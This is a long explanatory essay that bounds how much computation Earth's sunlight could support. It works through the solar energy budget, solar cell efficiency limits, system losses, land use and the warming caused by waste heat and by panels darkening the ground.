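# How much computation Earth's sunlight could support

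## What is being bounded, and how is the calculation built?

Every computer turns electricity into heat as it works, so how much computing a planet can run at once depends on the power available and the number of operations computers can perform per unit of energy. Sunlight is Earth's largest continuing supply of energy and delivers thousands of times what humanity now uses. A few writers have therefore asked how much computation people could run if they turned a large part of that sunlight into electricity for chips. They are mostly interested in artificial intelligence. If an AI system needs a known amount of computing, a ceiling on computing also limits how many such systems could run at once.

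The calculation is a single multiplication:

> compute = intercepted sunlight × capture fraction × share of electricity given to computing × FLOP/J

- Intercepted sunlight is the power of all the light that meets Earth's disc, before air and clouds take any of it. Clamons, in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, compiled estimates of the supply from research articles.
- The capture fraction is the share of that light that ends up as electricity delivered to users. It folds together the losses in the atmosphere, the area under panels, the efficiency of the panels, the gaps between them, and the losses in batteries and wires.
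- The computing share is the part of the electricity that goes to computers and not to heating, transport or factories.
- FLOP/J is the number of operations (FLOP) that a chip performs per joule of energy.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev laid the groundwork in 1964 with a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they command, but he did not estimate computation. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, estimated in 2020 how many brains, or computers as energy-efficient as brains, a planet covered in solar panels could sustain. He returned to the question in a June 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Casey Handmer, who founded a company that aims to make fuel from solar power, did the calculation in Nvidia chips in a March 2024 blog post, which *How to power the AIs. It's a crazy new world* (2024) quotes. Forethought's *How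 Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, considers the energy ceiling alongside ceilings for chips and software. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, ask when growing demand would reach the energy ceiling. Nachtrieb is at MIT's business school, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has a commercial interest in what happens after Earth reaches its limits.

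### Units

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, or some 1,200 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and all of humanity on about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Some authors prefer to give energy per year. Nachtrieb and Smith put world demand at 633 exajoules (633 × 10^18 joules) a year, which is the same 20 TW when divided by the 31.6 million seconds in a year.

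Sunlight limits the power available for computing rather than the total energy, so it sets a ceiling on computing per second. Nachtrieb and Smith compare fuel in the ground to a tank, which people can drain as fast as they like until it is empty, and sunlight to a flow, which never runs out but cannot be used faster than it arrives.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers that a chip stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Many texts write "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the rate, and the two are easy to confuse. A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying watts by FLOP per joule in the formula gives FLOP/s.

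The energy an operation uses depends partly on its number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so shorter formats are less precise. But a circuit that multiplies shorter numbers uses much less energy, because it needs fewer transistors and moves less data. A figure in FLOP/J therefore means little unless the format is given. AI developers have found that their models work well with low-precision numbers, and Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* describes AI chips as already using FP8 and FP4.

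Most estimates in this field are accurate only to within a factor of ten. The formula is a product, so a tenfold error in any term changes the total tenfold. But some terms are more tightly constrained than others. The capture fraction and the computing share cannot exceed 1, and astronomers know the intercepted sunlight to within about one per cent. FLOP/J has no equally obvious upper limit.

### One square kilometre

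Flat, reasonably sunny ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, the seasons and the weather. A square kilometre is a million square metres, so it receives about 200 megawatts (MW). Solar panels that covered it completely and converted 22% of the light would deliver about 44 MW.

Many of these estimates use Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, as their unit. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so the field's 44 MW would power about 63,000 of them. Nvidia rates each chip at roughly 10^15 FP16 operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, which gives the field a total of about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A job of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 days at that rate, but longer in practice because chips run below their full rating. The same 44 MW would cover about 36,000 of Altman's average queries every second.

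This calculation leaves out several factors that would lower the count. Real solar farms leave gaps between rows so that panels do not shade one another. The 44 MW is an average, so running the chips through the night requires batteries, which lose some of the energy they store. Cooling and networking also use power on top of the 700 watts.

The field's capture fraction is lower than the 22%, at about 13% before any allowance for gaps and batteries. An average square kilometre of the planet receives about 340 MW of sunlight above the atmosphere, and the field turns 44 MW of that into electricity.

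### Three kinds of bound

Depending on the numbers that go into it, the formula gives ceilings of very different kinds.

A physical bound uses values that no technology could beat. The clearest example is the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Nachtrieb and Smith call it a "hard physical limit", since no invention on the ground can make more light arrive. But it limits only a civilisation that stays on Earth and lives on sunlight. On Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, fusing the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release as much energy as Earth intercepts from the Sun in about three million years. If engineers learned to do this, they could in principle generate more power than the Sun delivers, and they would then be limited by the extra heat on top of the Sun's.

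An engineering bound uses values that someone judges attainable, such as those for a better solar panel or a more energy-efficient chip than today's. These values are guesses about technology and can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. An unforeseen device can exceed an engineering bound, while a physical bound stays true even if panels never improve.

The third kind of limit depends on what people would accept. Panels on all land would collect about a hundred times as much sunlight as panels on 1% of it, but choosing how much to cover means deciding what happens to farms, forests and towns. The gap between physical and acceptable limits is even clearer for climate. Nachtrieb and Smith place their ceiling for waste heat at the point where Earth's surface reaches 100 °C. That is arguable as a physical limit, but voters would reject far less warming. Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview,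 treats heat as a shared problem like climate change and imagines states receiving quotas for it. States would have to negotiate such a ceiling, and it would hold only as long as they complied.

Not every term in the formula fits just one of these kinds. Intercepted sunlight is physics. The computing share is almost wholly a choice. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and supposed that this could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, without claiming that 10–30% is a natural limit. Nachtrieb and Smith give AI 1.5% for 2024, which looks like the figure for data centres of every kind. The discrepancy affects estimates of how fast AI's demand is growing but hardly changes the ceiling, which depends on the final share. The capture fraction combines the physics of light, the quality of panels and the politics of land. Shulman's working assumption,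 that people might harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight, covers both what very good panels could collect and how much energy use the planet could sustain. Two authors who agree on every fact can still publish totals that differ a hundredfold if one assumes that panels cover the oceans and the other excludes even farmland.

These bounds are upper limits, not forecasts. A bound can refute a claim that Earth will run more computation than its sunlight can power, or at least show that the claim requires another source of energy. It doesn't show that people will come anywhere near the limit. Forethought gives the same caveat about its own numbers, because diminishing returns, regulation or something else could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit. The 63,000 chips in the worked example would be installed only if someone wanted them, paid for them and got permission for the field.

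### Why energy, and not something else?

Today, other limits, such as the cost of chips and the capacity to make them, often apply before energy does. Shulman put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2024. At that price, the chips for the square kilometre would cost about $1.9 billion, and the buyer would also have to find a factory with the capacity to make them. The argument that energy is the final limit applies to a later stage, when machines make machines.

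Shulman argues that the supply of workers currently limits physical growth, because a new factory adds little if nobody can staff it. He argues that if AI systems could do the planning and robots the manual labour, factories could make chips, robots, solar panels and more factories without waiting for human workers, and the total stock of machinery could double repeatedly. Repeated doubling eventually exhausts anything in fixed supply, so expansion on Earth would stop when there was no space for more solar panels, when waste heat would raise the temperature too far, or when metals ran short.

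Shulman points to cyanobacteria, which can double on sunlight in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, which takes a couple of days, to show that fast self-copying is physically possible. These examples are weak evidence of how fast industry could copy itself, because a cell builds itself from what is dissolved in the water around it, while a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

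*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) works from national accounts instead. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that machines fill every job and computed the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow by reinvesting its output. In his calculation, physical output doubled roughly every year, with no new technology beyond the AI and the robots. The exact rate matters less here than the finding that such an economy could make all its own inputs except raw materials and energy.

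Energy should limit growth before materials do. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a steep rise in the cost of ore would barely slow growth. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and he thinks climate damage would limit coal and gas before scarcity did, which would push a growing machine economy towards solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. A more basic reason is that people can melt down a worn-out machine and reuse its copper, but the energy a chip uses leaves as low-grade heat, so an H100 needs another 700 joules every second.

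Altman, who runs OpenAI, a company that sells AI, concludes from the same picture that the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of electricity as the production of data centres becomes automatic. He gives no calculation to support this.

The argument seems to me*—*to any reader who follows the numbers*—*weaker at the top of the range than at the bottom.

Binder answers the worry that some tasks will resist automation by arguing that if humans must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. But sunlight exceeds present energy use by a factor of thousands, so reaching the ceiling would take nearly complete automation. Binder expects the last tasks to be automated in the meantime, which may be right but is a further assumption. He also finds enough minerals for economies "far larger than today's", but this does not establish that there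 are enough to cover whole continents with solar panels.

Nachtrieb and Smith take the growth of demand as given and leave out the rest of industry, other raw materials and climate change. Their ceilings are therefore the levels at which energy would stop growth if nothing else had stopped it earlier.

Machines also do not yet build machines on a significant scale. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. It predicts that robots will speed up robot production only once many capable ones are already at work.

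## How much of Earth's sunlight could become electricity for computers?

### From orbit to the ground

In space near Earth, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square metre that faces the Sun. *The Global Energy Balance as Represented in Atmospheric Reanalyses* (Wild and Bosilovich, 2024) treats this as the best current estimate. Some older climate datasets used 1,365 watts, about 0.3% more.

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 km and an area of about 127.5 million km². Multiplying that area by 1,361 watts per square metre gives the total supply:

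> 1,361 W/m² × 127.5 × 10^12 m² ≈ 173,500 TW

A sphere's surface area is four times that of its cross-section, so the same power spread over the whole planet, including the night side, averages 340 W/m².

Much of this sunlight never reaches the ground. According to the reference estimates that Wild and Bosilovich compare, Earth reflects 99 to 102 W/m² back to space (about 30%), the air absorbs 74 to 80, and 185 to 187 reaches the surface. These figures add up to more than the incoming 340 W/m² because about 25 W/m² hits the ground and bounces back towards space, so it is counted both as reaching the surface and as reflected. A panel lying on the ground would catch this light before it bounced, so 185 is the right figure here. Over Earth's 510 million km², it comes to about 94,000 TW, or 54% of the original supply.

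The surface figure is less certain than the one for space because researchers estimate it partly with models, whereas satellites can measure what enters and leaves the top of the atmosphere. Ten reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather from observations and a model, give values from 186 to 193 W/m². These differ by about 4% at most, which hardly matters here.

Clouds make the largest difference. *Earth's Energy Budget Diagram*, from UCAR, an American consortium of universities that study the atmosphere, puts reflection at 100 W/m² with clouds and 53 W/m² without them. Under permanently clear skies, Earth's surface would receive about 245 W/m² rather than 185. Over the whole planet, the difference is about 30,000 TW, which is more than the sunlight that falls on all the world's land.

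Land, including Greenland and Antarctica, covers about 149 million km² and receives an average of 184 W/m² of sunlight, or 27,400 TW in total. The oceans get almost the same light per square metre and receive the remaining 67,000 TW or so.

Popular accounts often give different totals. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization*, a university course page, gives 36,000 TW for land, which is too high because it subtracts the reflected light but not the light that the air absorbs. It then halves the area to spare forests and ice, and concludes that the energy collected would be 10,000 times what people need, though its own figures give about 1,000 times. Clamons gets about 60,000 TW at the ground, which is a third too little. He starts from 122,400 TW, which is close to what remains after reflection, and then takes off about half for the atmosphere, apparently subtracting much of the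 reflection twice.

### What a cell can convert

A solar cell is a slice of semiconductor in which light frees electrons, and a junction between two layers drives them into a circuit. A photon can free an electron only if its energy is at least the semiconductor's band gap, which is 1.1 electronvolts (eV) for silicon. An infrared photon of 0.8 eV therefore passes through silicon. A blue photon of 2.8 eV frees one electron, which keeps about 1.1 eV and loses the other 1.7 eV as heat almost at once.

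No material avoids both losses, because a smaller gap uses more of the photons but gets less energy from each, and a larger gap does the reverse. Better manufacturing can't remove a third loss, because any material that absorbs light must also emit some, and the cell loses a freed electron for each photon emitted. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser combined these effects and calculated a maximum efficiency of about 30%, treating the Sun as a uniformly glowing body at 6,000 K. With the actual spectrum at the ground, the Shockley–Queisser limit is 33.7%, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026). Silicon's gap is slightly too small for the best result, and EPFL, the Swiss technical university, puts silicon's maximum at about 32%. Silicon also loses energy when one freed electron falls back and passes its energy to another,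 which lowers its practical limit to roughly 29.4%.

Manufacturers are already close to silicon's efficiency limit. Longi's record single-junction silicon cell has an efficiency of 28.29%, a September result that a German institute confirmed (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). Silicon therefore has about one percentage point left to gain.

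Solar cells can exceed the single-junction limit by stacking junctions. The top layer has a large band gap and converts blue light at high voltage, while the layers below absorb the light that passes through it. The idealised calculation that gives 30% for one junction gives 42% for two and 49% for three. Each extra layer adds less than the one before. EPFL gives the limit for infinitely many layers as 68.7% in ordinary sunlight and 86.8% in concentrated sunlight.

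The 86.8% often given as the ultimate limit for solar power is a poor guide to what a planet could collect, because it assumes that lenses or mirrors concentrate sunlight as far as physics allows, about 46,400 times. *Transition Metal Dichalcogenides Multijunction Solar Cells Toward the Multicolor Limit* (2026) derives that value from the Sun's apparent size in the sky. Concentration helps because a bare cell receives light from one small disc of sky but emits it in every direction, and perfect optics would remove that mismatch. But a lens can't concentrate light that clouds and haze have scattered, and it doesn't increase the total sunlight falling on its own area. For flat panels under a real sky, 68.7% is the more relevant limit.

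Even that is out of practical reach. Peters et al. (2023), in *Practical limits of multijunction solar cells*, modelled the effect of changes in the colour of sunlight through the day and the year. Junctions in series must all carry the same current, so a junction that gets too little light of its colour limits the current in the others. For Denver, without concentration, they found that this cuts the achievable efficiency to 51% and that the best design has fewer than nine junctions. Wiring each junction separately avoids the mismatch but causes optical losses that have a similar effect.

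The best laboratory stacks of 2020 had six junctions and converted 39.2% of ordinary sunlight, or over 47% of concentrated light. The most promising design for mass production has two junctions. It adds a thin film of perovskite, a crystalline material, on top of silicon. pv Europe gives 43% as the limit for this pair and reports a record of 35.5% from July 2026, by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi. Many records for single cells come from samples about the size of a fingernail, so they overstate how efficient installed panels would be. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists the figures for modules, the framed panels that people install. The best large silicon module converts 26.4%. The best silicon–perovskite module of similar size, 1.7 square metres, converts 29.4%, and a three-junction module one-twentieth as large reached 34.4%, the record for any module that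 does not concentrate light.

Silicon cells on sale convert 22 to 24% of sunlight into electricity, according to *Celle solari tandem perovskite silicio* (2026) on the Italian environmental site Ecoblog. It adds that makers guarantee silicon panels for 25 to 30 years, but perovskite degrades in moisture, oxygen and heat, and nobody has yet shown with independent long-term data that a commercial perovskite-silicon tandem panel would last as long. A panel that converts 30% but lasts ten years might be a worse choice than one that converts 23% and lasts thirty.

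Today's panels turn 22% of sunlight into electricity, and no flat panel can exceed 68.7%. Better cells could therefore raise the total only about threefold, much less than covering more ground could.

### Four areas

Electricity before system losses is area times average sunlight times panel efficiency. For 1% of land:

> 1.49 × 10^12 m² × 184 W/m² × 0.22 ≈ 60 TW

The other cases use the same formula but assume somewhat more efficient panels, because covering so much ground would take a long time and manufacturers would improve their panels in the meantime. The 25% efficiency in the middle rows is a little below the record for a silicon module, and the 30% in the last row is slightly above the record for a large tandem module.

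| Area set aside for panels | Sunlight on it | Panel efficiency | Electricity before losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 274 TW | 22% | about 60 TW |
| 10% of land | 2,740 TW | 25% | about 700 TW |
| All land | 27,400 TW | 25% | about 7,000 TW |
| Whole surface of Earth | 94,000 TW | 30% | about 28,000 TW |

If all the panels were 22% efficient, the last three figures would be about 600, 6,000 and 21,000 TW, so assuming that panels will improve raises the figures by at most a third.

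One per cent of land is 1.5 million km², roughly the size of Mongolia. The table's estimate for this area is conservative because it uses average sunlight, and anyone covering so little land would start with the sunniest places. At 250 W/m², typical of a good desert, the same area and panels would deliver 80 TW. The all-land estimate can't be raised this way because it already includes every site.

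### What the system loses

A typical solar farm has panels on less than half of its area, in tilted, widely spaced rows, because land is cheap and the owner wants the most from each panel. Tilting raises a panel's output but not the amount of light that falls on the field. Once land became the main constraint, builders would lay panels flatter and closer together, and might cover 80 or 90% of the ground, leaving room for access and drainage.

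Dust, pollen and bird droppings on solar panels commonly block a few per cent of the light, and more in deserts, where water for cleaning is also scarce. Silicon panels lose around half a per cent of their output each year, so over a thirty-year life they average about 7% less than when new. Manufacturers rate panels at 25 °C, but panels in the sun are usually much hotter and convert less of the light to electricity. Heat and losses in the electronics that condition the current together reduce output by roughly another 10%.

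Running chips through the night would require a huge number of batteries, which is a bigger problem than the electricity lost in storage. If chips draw constant power and the Sun follows an idealised twelve-hour arc, about 55% of each day's electricity has to pass through storage. Batteries return perhaps 88% of what goes into them, so the loss is about 7% of all output. Each terawatt of steady supply needs around 13 terawatt-hours of storage, while the world bought roughly one terawatt-hour of batteries in 2024.

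Operators could avoid storage by switching the chips off at night, but at present prices the chips cost far more than the storage needed to keep them running. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs about 9 kilowatt-hours to run through the night. Storage for that would cost about $1,400, at an assumed $150 per kilowatt-hour. If chips became very cheap, as the argument about machines making machines implies, switching them off at night could become the better choice. Operators might then build computers all around the planet and move the work to wherever the Sun is shining.

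Batteries do little to make up for weaker sunlight in winter. A World Bank map reproduced by Penn State shows that one kilowatt of panels yields between 730 and 2,337 kilowatt-hours a year depending on location, and the places with the lowest yields also have the largest seasonal swings. A data centre in northern Canada would have to either install enough panels for December and waste much of their output in June, or run fewer chips in winter.

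Electricity grids lose somewhat under a tenth of what they carry. Computing can lose less than most industries because the computers can sit next to the panels, and sending data through optical fibre is far cheaper than sending power through wires. The allowance for losses should also include cooling and other overheads, which use power after it reaches the user but perform no operations. An ordinary data centre draws about 50% more power than its computers use, while the best draw at most 10% more.

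People also have to replace the panels, which takes energy. A panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to generate the energy used to make it, including mining and refining. In his 2020 estimate, Shulman used figures of about a year, varying with the technology and the site. He noted that payback in money takes several times longer because labour and equipment cost more than energy. If a panel lasts thirty years, one year of output is a little over 3% of what it generates, and replacing batteries might bring the total to 4 or 5%.

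That is the energy needed to maintain a finished system, and expanding one takes far more. If the stock of panels doubled every year and each panel took a year to generate the energy used to make it, about 69% of all output would go into making new panels. Computers and everything else would share the rest. Once panels filled the available area, this extra energy would no longer be needed.

For each loss, the table gives the share of output that remains. Except for the payback time, these figures are rough engineering allowances, not measurements of any existing system at this scale.

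| Loss | Poor | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between panels | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Dirt | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Ageing | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Hot panels and electronics | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Night storage | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Transmission | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Cooling and overheads | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Replacing panels and batteries | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All together | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

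The middle column gives a loss factor of about one half. Spacing and cooling account for most of the difference between the columns, and both depend more on builders' priorities than on technology. Halving the electricity in the four cases leaves about 30, 350, 3,500 and 14,000 TW for computers, if people used it for nothing else.

### Compared with what people use now

After losses, the panels on 1% of land would supply one and a half times the 20 TW that humanity consumes today. This comparison understates what the panels could do, because much of today's 20 TW is lost as waste heat from engines and power stations. Humanity uses about 3.6 TW of electricity. Supplying the full 20 TW after losses would take around 900,000 km², or 0.6% of land, if each square kilometre produced as much as the sunny one described earlier.

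Solar panels now produce a small fraction of this. Clamons, citing the Energy Institute's 2025 review, puts their average output in 2024 at about 0.24 TW. Output had been growing by about 30% a year, and if that continued, it would be about 0.4 TW in 2026. The smallest of the four cases is therefore about 75 times what the world's panels deliver now, after losses, and the largest is 35,000 times.

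Shulman's later working assumption is that people might harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight. Five percent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts is about 8,700 TW, which is more than the all-land case yields even before losses. Reaching his range with panels like these would require covering a large part of the oceans.

### Deserts, ice and farms

Deserts cover about a third of the land, roughly three times the area needed for the 10% case, so the solar farms would not have to replace any farms or forests. Deserts are also sunny, and their distance from cities matters less for computers than for other users of electricity, because computers can be placed near the solar farms. But people and wildlife live in deserts, and a solar farm that levels the ground destroys most of what lived there. Clamons ranks this damage only slightly below that of paving the land for houses and car parks.

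Ice covers roughly a tenth of the land, nearly all of it in Antarctica and Greenland. The average of 184 W/m² includes this land, but it would be among the last places anyone built solar panels. Near the poles the Sun doesn't rise for months, snow buries equipment, and covering white ice with dark panels would add to warming.

Farming is harder to move. Clamons says it takes about 45% of arable land, but that number matches the usual estimates of its share of habitable land. Those estimates put farmland at about 48 million km², or a third of all land. If people kept farms, forests and ice free of panels, about 45 million km² would remain, most of it desert and scrub. At 25% efficiency, panels covering that area would generate about 2,000 TW before losses and 1,000 TW after. They would also cover every town and nature reserve outside the forests, so a few hundred terawatts seems to me a more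 believable ceiling if people want the world to look something like it does now.

People could free land by changing what they eat. Clamons cites an estimate that a plant-based diet would cut the need for farmland by 75%, freeing an area equal to nearly a quarter of the world's land. Panels can also share fields with crops, some of which grow better in partial shade, but these fields generate less electricity than fields used only for panels. In principle, people could make food from electricity. The food eaten by eight billion people supplies about 0.8 TW, and even a very wasteful process could produce it with a few per cent of the 350 TW in the 10% case. Nobody has fed a population this way, so the calculation shows only that energy would not be the obstacle.

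### Wild plants and plankton

Clamons's estimate that all the crops, forests, grasslands and plankton on Earth use about 0.5% of the sunlight the surface absorbs looks too low. He uses the energy content of glucose to convert 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, an estimate of what managed crops, wood and pasture take up, into 1,700 gigawatts of stored energy. But glucose holds about 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so the result should be 9,900 gigawatts, nearly six times as much. A glucose molecule contains six carbon atoms, so he may have divided by six by mistake. Correcting this and using Wild and Bosilovich's figure for absorbed light raises the share to about 2%.

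Even 2% gives a misleading picture of the competition between panels and plants. Clamons works backwards from the amount of plant matter produced, assuming that plants turn 10% of the light they absorb into biomass. Handmer, who reviewed the article, objected that efficiency is more usually measured against all the light that falls on a plant, and that by this measure the best plants reach about 1% at peak growth. Panels and plants compete for area, because a wheat field needs sun across the whole field, however little of it ends up in the grain.

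Clamons argues that people will fight over land, water and nutrients long before they run short of sunlight. He is right about the two smaller cases but wrong about the larger ones. Panels over all land would block the light from nearly every land plant, and panels over the sea would do the same to the plankton that carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis and feed almost everything else in the ocean. Generating 28,000 TW would mean accepting the loss of all that life.

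### Shulman's thousandfold

Shulman claimed in 2020 that panels across the Earth could supply a thousand times the energy that civilisation uses, and more than a hundred times what the biosphere produces. He argued for using deserts and oceans because plants make poor use of them. Deserts lack water, and the open ocean, which covers 71% of the planet, lacks nutrients and is only about a third as productive as land. Solar panels need neither water nor nutrients. He pointed to floating solar farms on reservoirs, which one analyst thought cost 10 to 15% more than those on land, and to small installations near the coast of the Maldives that had withstood severe wind and weather.

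Shulman expected falling panel prices to offset the added cost of platforms. Solar panels had become at least 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total ever made. If that total grew five-thousandfold, a 20% rate would cut the price about fifteenfold, and a 30% rate would cut it about seventy-fivefold. He added that the demand would have to come from either centuries of population growth or AI and robots that expand the economy faster than people can.

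The weak point in the case for solar panels at sea is the platform. The price trend he extended over twelve doublings is for panels, and there is no comparable record for structures in the open sea, which is on average 3.7 km deep and has storms that don't occur on reservoirs. Platforms in sheltered lagoons provide little evidence about how platforms would fare in the middle of the Pacific. The case for deserts doesn't depend on platforms, since people already build solar farms there.

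His result is about right because two errors roughly cancel. He assumed that clouds, air and the angle of the Sun reduce the available sunlight by about a factor of four, to 43,000 TW, but the measured figure is 94,000 TW, about twice as much. In the other direction, he used the efficiency of the best laboratory cells of the time, 39.2% without concentration, and did not fully allow for system losses, which halve the output. The measured sunlight, his cell efficiency and a loss factor of one half give about 18,000 TW, or 900 times present use. With 30% panels, the result is 700 times present use. The biosphere stores about 135 TW once the glucose conversion is corrected, so his hundredfold ratio also holds, though only just with 30% panels.

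Both claims need the sea. On land alone, with the same laboratory cells and the same losses, the thousandfold increase shrinks to about 270.

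## How much of that power could be used without overheating the planet?

### Earth's heat balance

Earth gains nearly all its energy as sunlight and loses it as infrared radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm body radiates from each square metre of its surface:

> P = σT^4

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 W/m²/K^4. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a body that warms by 1% radiates about 4% more. A planet that absorbs more energy than it radiates therefore warms until the two match.

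Of the 340 W/m² of sunlight that arrives, Earth reflects about 100 and absorbs about 240. Setting σT^4 equal to 240 W/m² gives a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C, and satellites measure about 240 W/m² of infrared leaving the planet. But the surface averages 288 K, or 15 °C, and radiates about 390 W/m².

The greenhouse effect causes the difference. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and clouds absorb most of the infrared that leaves the ground and emit infrared themselves, some of it back down. The radiation that escapes to space comes on average from about 5 km up. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, so the air there is about 33 °C colder than the ground.

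Earth can lose any amount of heat if it gets hot enough, so a limit on heat is really a limit on temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith set theirs at the boiling point of water and call it the "Kelvin limit".

### New heat and old heat

A chip turns almost all the energy it draws into heat within moments. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a paper on how energy use could warm a planet, treats waste heat as roughly equal to energy use for technology in general, though it notes that waste heat could in theory be lower. The approximation is better for computing than for most industries because a chip stores almost none of the energy it uses. Whether computing warms the planet therefore depends on where the energy came from.

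Using coal, uranium or fusion fuel releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Power stations also turn only part of their heat into electricity. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, assume 35–50%, so each watt of electricity adds two to three watts of heat to the environment.

Power beamed down from orbit also adds heat to Earth, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) points out that orbit offers practically limitless room for panels, but the extra room doesn't reduce the heat added by the power they send down.

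A solar panel on the ground is different. The sunlight was going to land there anyway, and most of it would have warmed the soil. The panel sends about a fifth of it to a chip, which turns it into heat somewhere else, and the planet's total stays the same. The exception is light that the ground would have reflected back to space. Panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, and Cowern and Ahn give the heat they add as:

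> extra heat = (ground albedo − panel albedo) × sunlight × area

Albedo is the share of light that a surface reflects. The formula for added heat doesn't include the panel's efficiency, so a more efficient panel on the same field produces more electricity without adding more heat.

### 1,200 terawatts from other sources

Suppose people released 1,200 TW of heat, sixty times the power humanity uses now, from sources other than sunlight reaching the ground. Over Earth's 510 million km², that is about 2.4 W/m², or 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, Earth's radiating temperature would rise by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.6 °C. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* uses a slightly fuller model, with separate layers for the air and the surface. Its formula multiplies 114 °C by the added heat as a share of incoming sunlight, which gives a warming of 0.8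 °C.

Neither figure includes climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more infrared, melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water, and clouds change. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.9 W/m², would eventually warm the surface by 3 °C. At that rate, 1,200 TW would warm it by about 1.8 °C. Cowern and Ahn use a higher sensitivity, 3–4 °C for nearly 3 W/m², which would make the warming 2.4 °C or more.

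On the central estimate, limiting warming to 1 °C would allow about 670 TW of new heat. Within that limit, power stations of the kind Cowern and Ahn describe could deliver only 235–335 TW of electricity. Humanity's present energy use of 20 TW amounts to 0.04 W/m², enough to warm the planet by a few hundredths of a degree.

### Bright sand and dark water

Cowern and Ahn put the albedo of hot, flat desert at 0.25–0.45 and that of panels at a few per cent. Take a desert with an albedo of 0.35, sunlight of 250 W/m² and panels that reflect 5%:

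> (0.35 − 0.05) × 250 W/m² = 75 W/m² of extra heat

At 22% efficiency, the same square metre generates 55 W of electricity, so the added heat exceeds the electricity. Open water reflects only about 6%. Over the sea, with 185 W/m² of sunlight, the calculation becomes:

> (0.06 − 0.05) × 185 W/m² ≈ 2 W/m² of extra heat

The panel there generates about 41 W. A slightly more reflective panel, with an albedo of 0.10, would absorb less sunlight than the water it covered and would cool the planet a little.

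The formula overstates the effect somewhat, because air and clouds stop part of the light that the ground reflects before it gets to space. *Radiative forcing reduced by early twenty-first century increase in land albedo* uses satellite data to show that snow-free land became 2.2% more reflective between 2001 and 2020, and estimates that this reduced the heat Earth absorbs by 0.164 W/m². If such land reflects about 20% of sunlight, the formula would give 0.23 W/m². By this rough check, about 70% of the extra reflected light reaches space. That correction lowers the desert panel's heat to 52 W for its 55 W of electricity, which is about the same as power beamed from orbit and a third to a half as much as a power station would release.

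Existing solar farms darken the ground far less than this. In *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to compare 116 large farms with the land around them, before and after construction. Albedo fell by 0.016 on average and by 0.025 on barren land. The largest fall, at a site in Arabia, was 0.088. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide* (2024) reports a similar median fall, 0.0128, and notes that simulations have used much larger ones.

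These measurements are good evidence about today's solar farms but a poor guide to a planet short of land, because satellite pixels hundreds of metres wide blend the panels with the wide gaps between their rows. Xu and colleagues cite a field study in the Gobi Desert that found albedo fell by 0.14, from 0.23 to 0.09. Packing panels tightly over pale sand would lower albedo by more than 0.14.

### The four capture cases

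The table shows the formula's results for the four areas, with the 70% correction, if panels cover each area completely and reflect 5% to 10% of the sunlight. In the first two rows, the panels are on bright desert that receives 250 W/m² of sunlight. The other rows use average albedos of 0.26 for land, including the ice sheets, and 0.08 for the ocean, including sea ice.

| Area under panels | Extra heat, averaged over Earth | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
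|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 0.13–0.15 W/m² | under 0.1 °C | about 0.1 °C |
| 10% of land | 1.3–1.5 W/m² | 0.4–0.5 °C | 1.0–1.2 °C |
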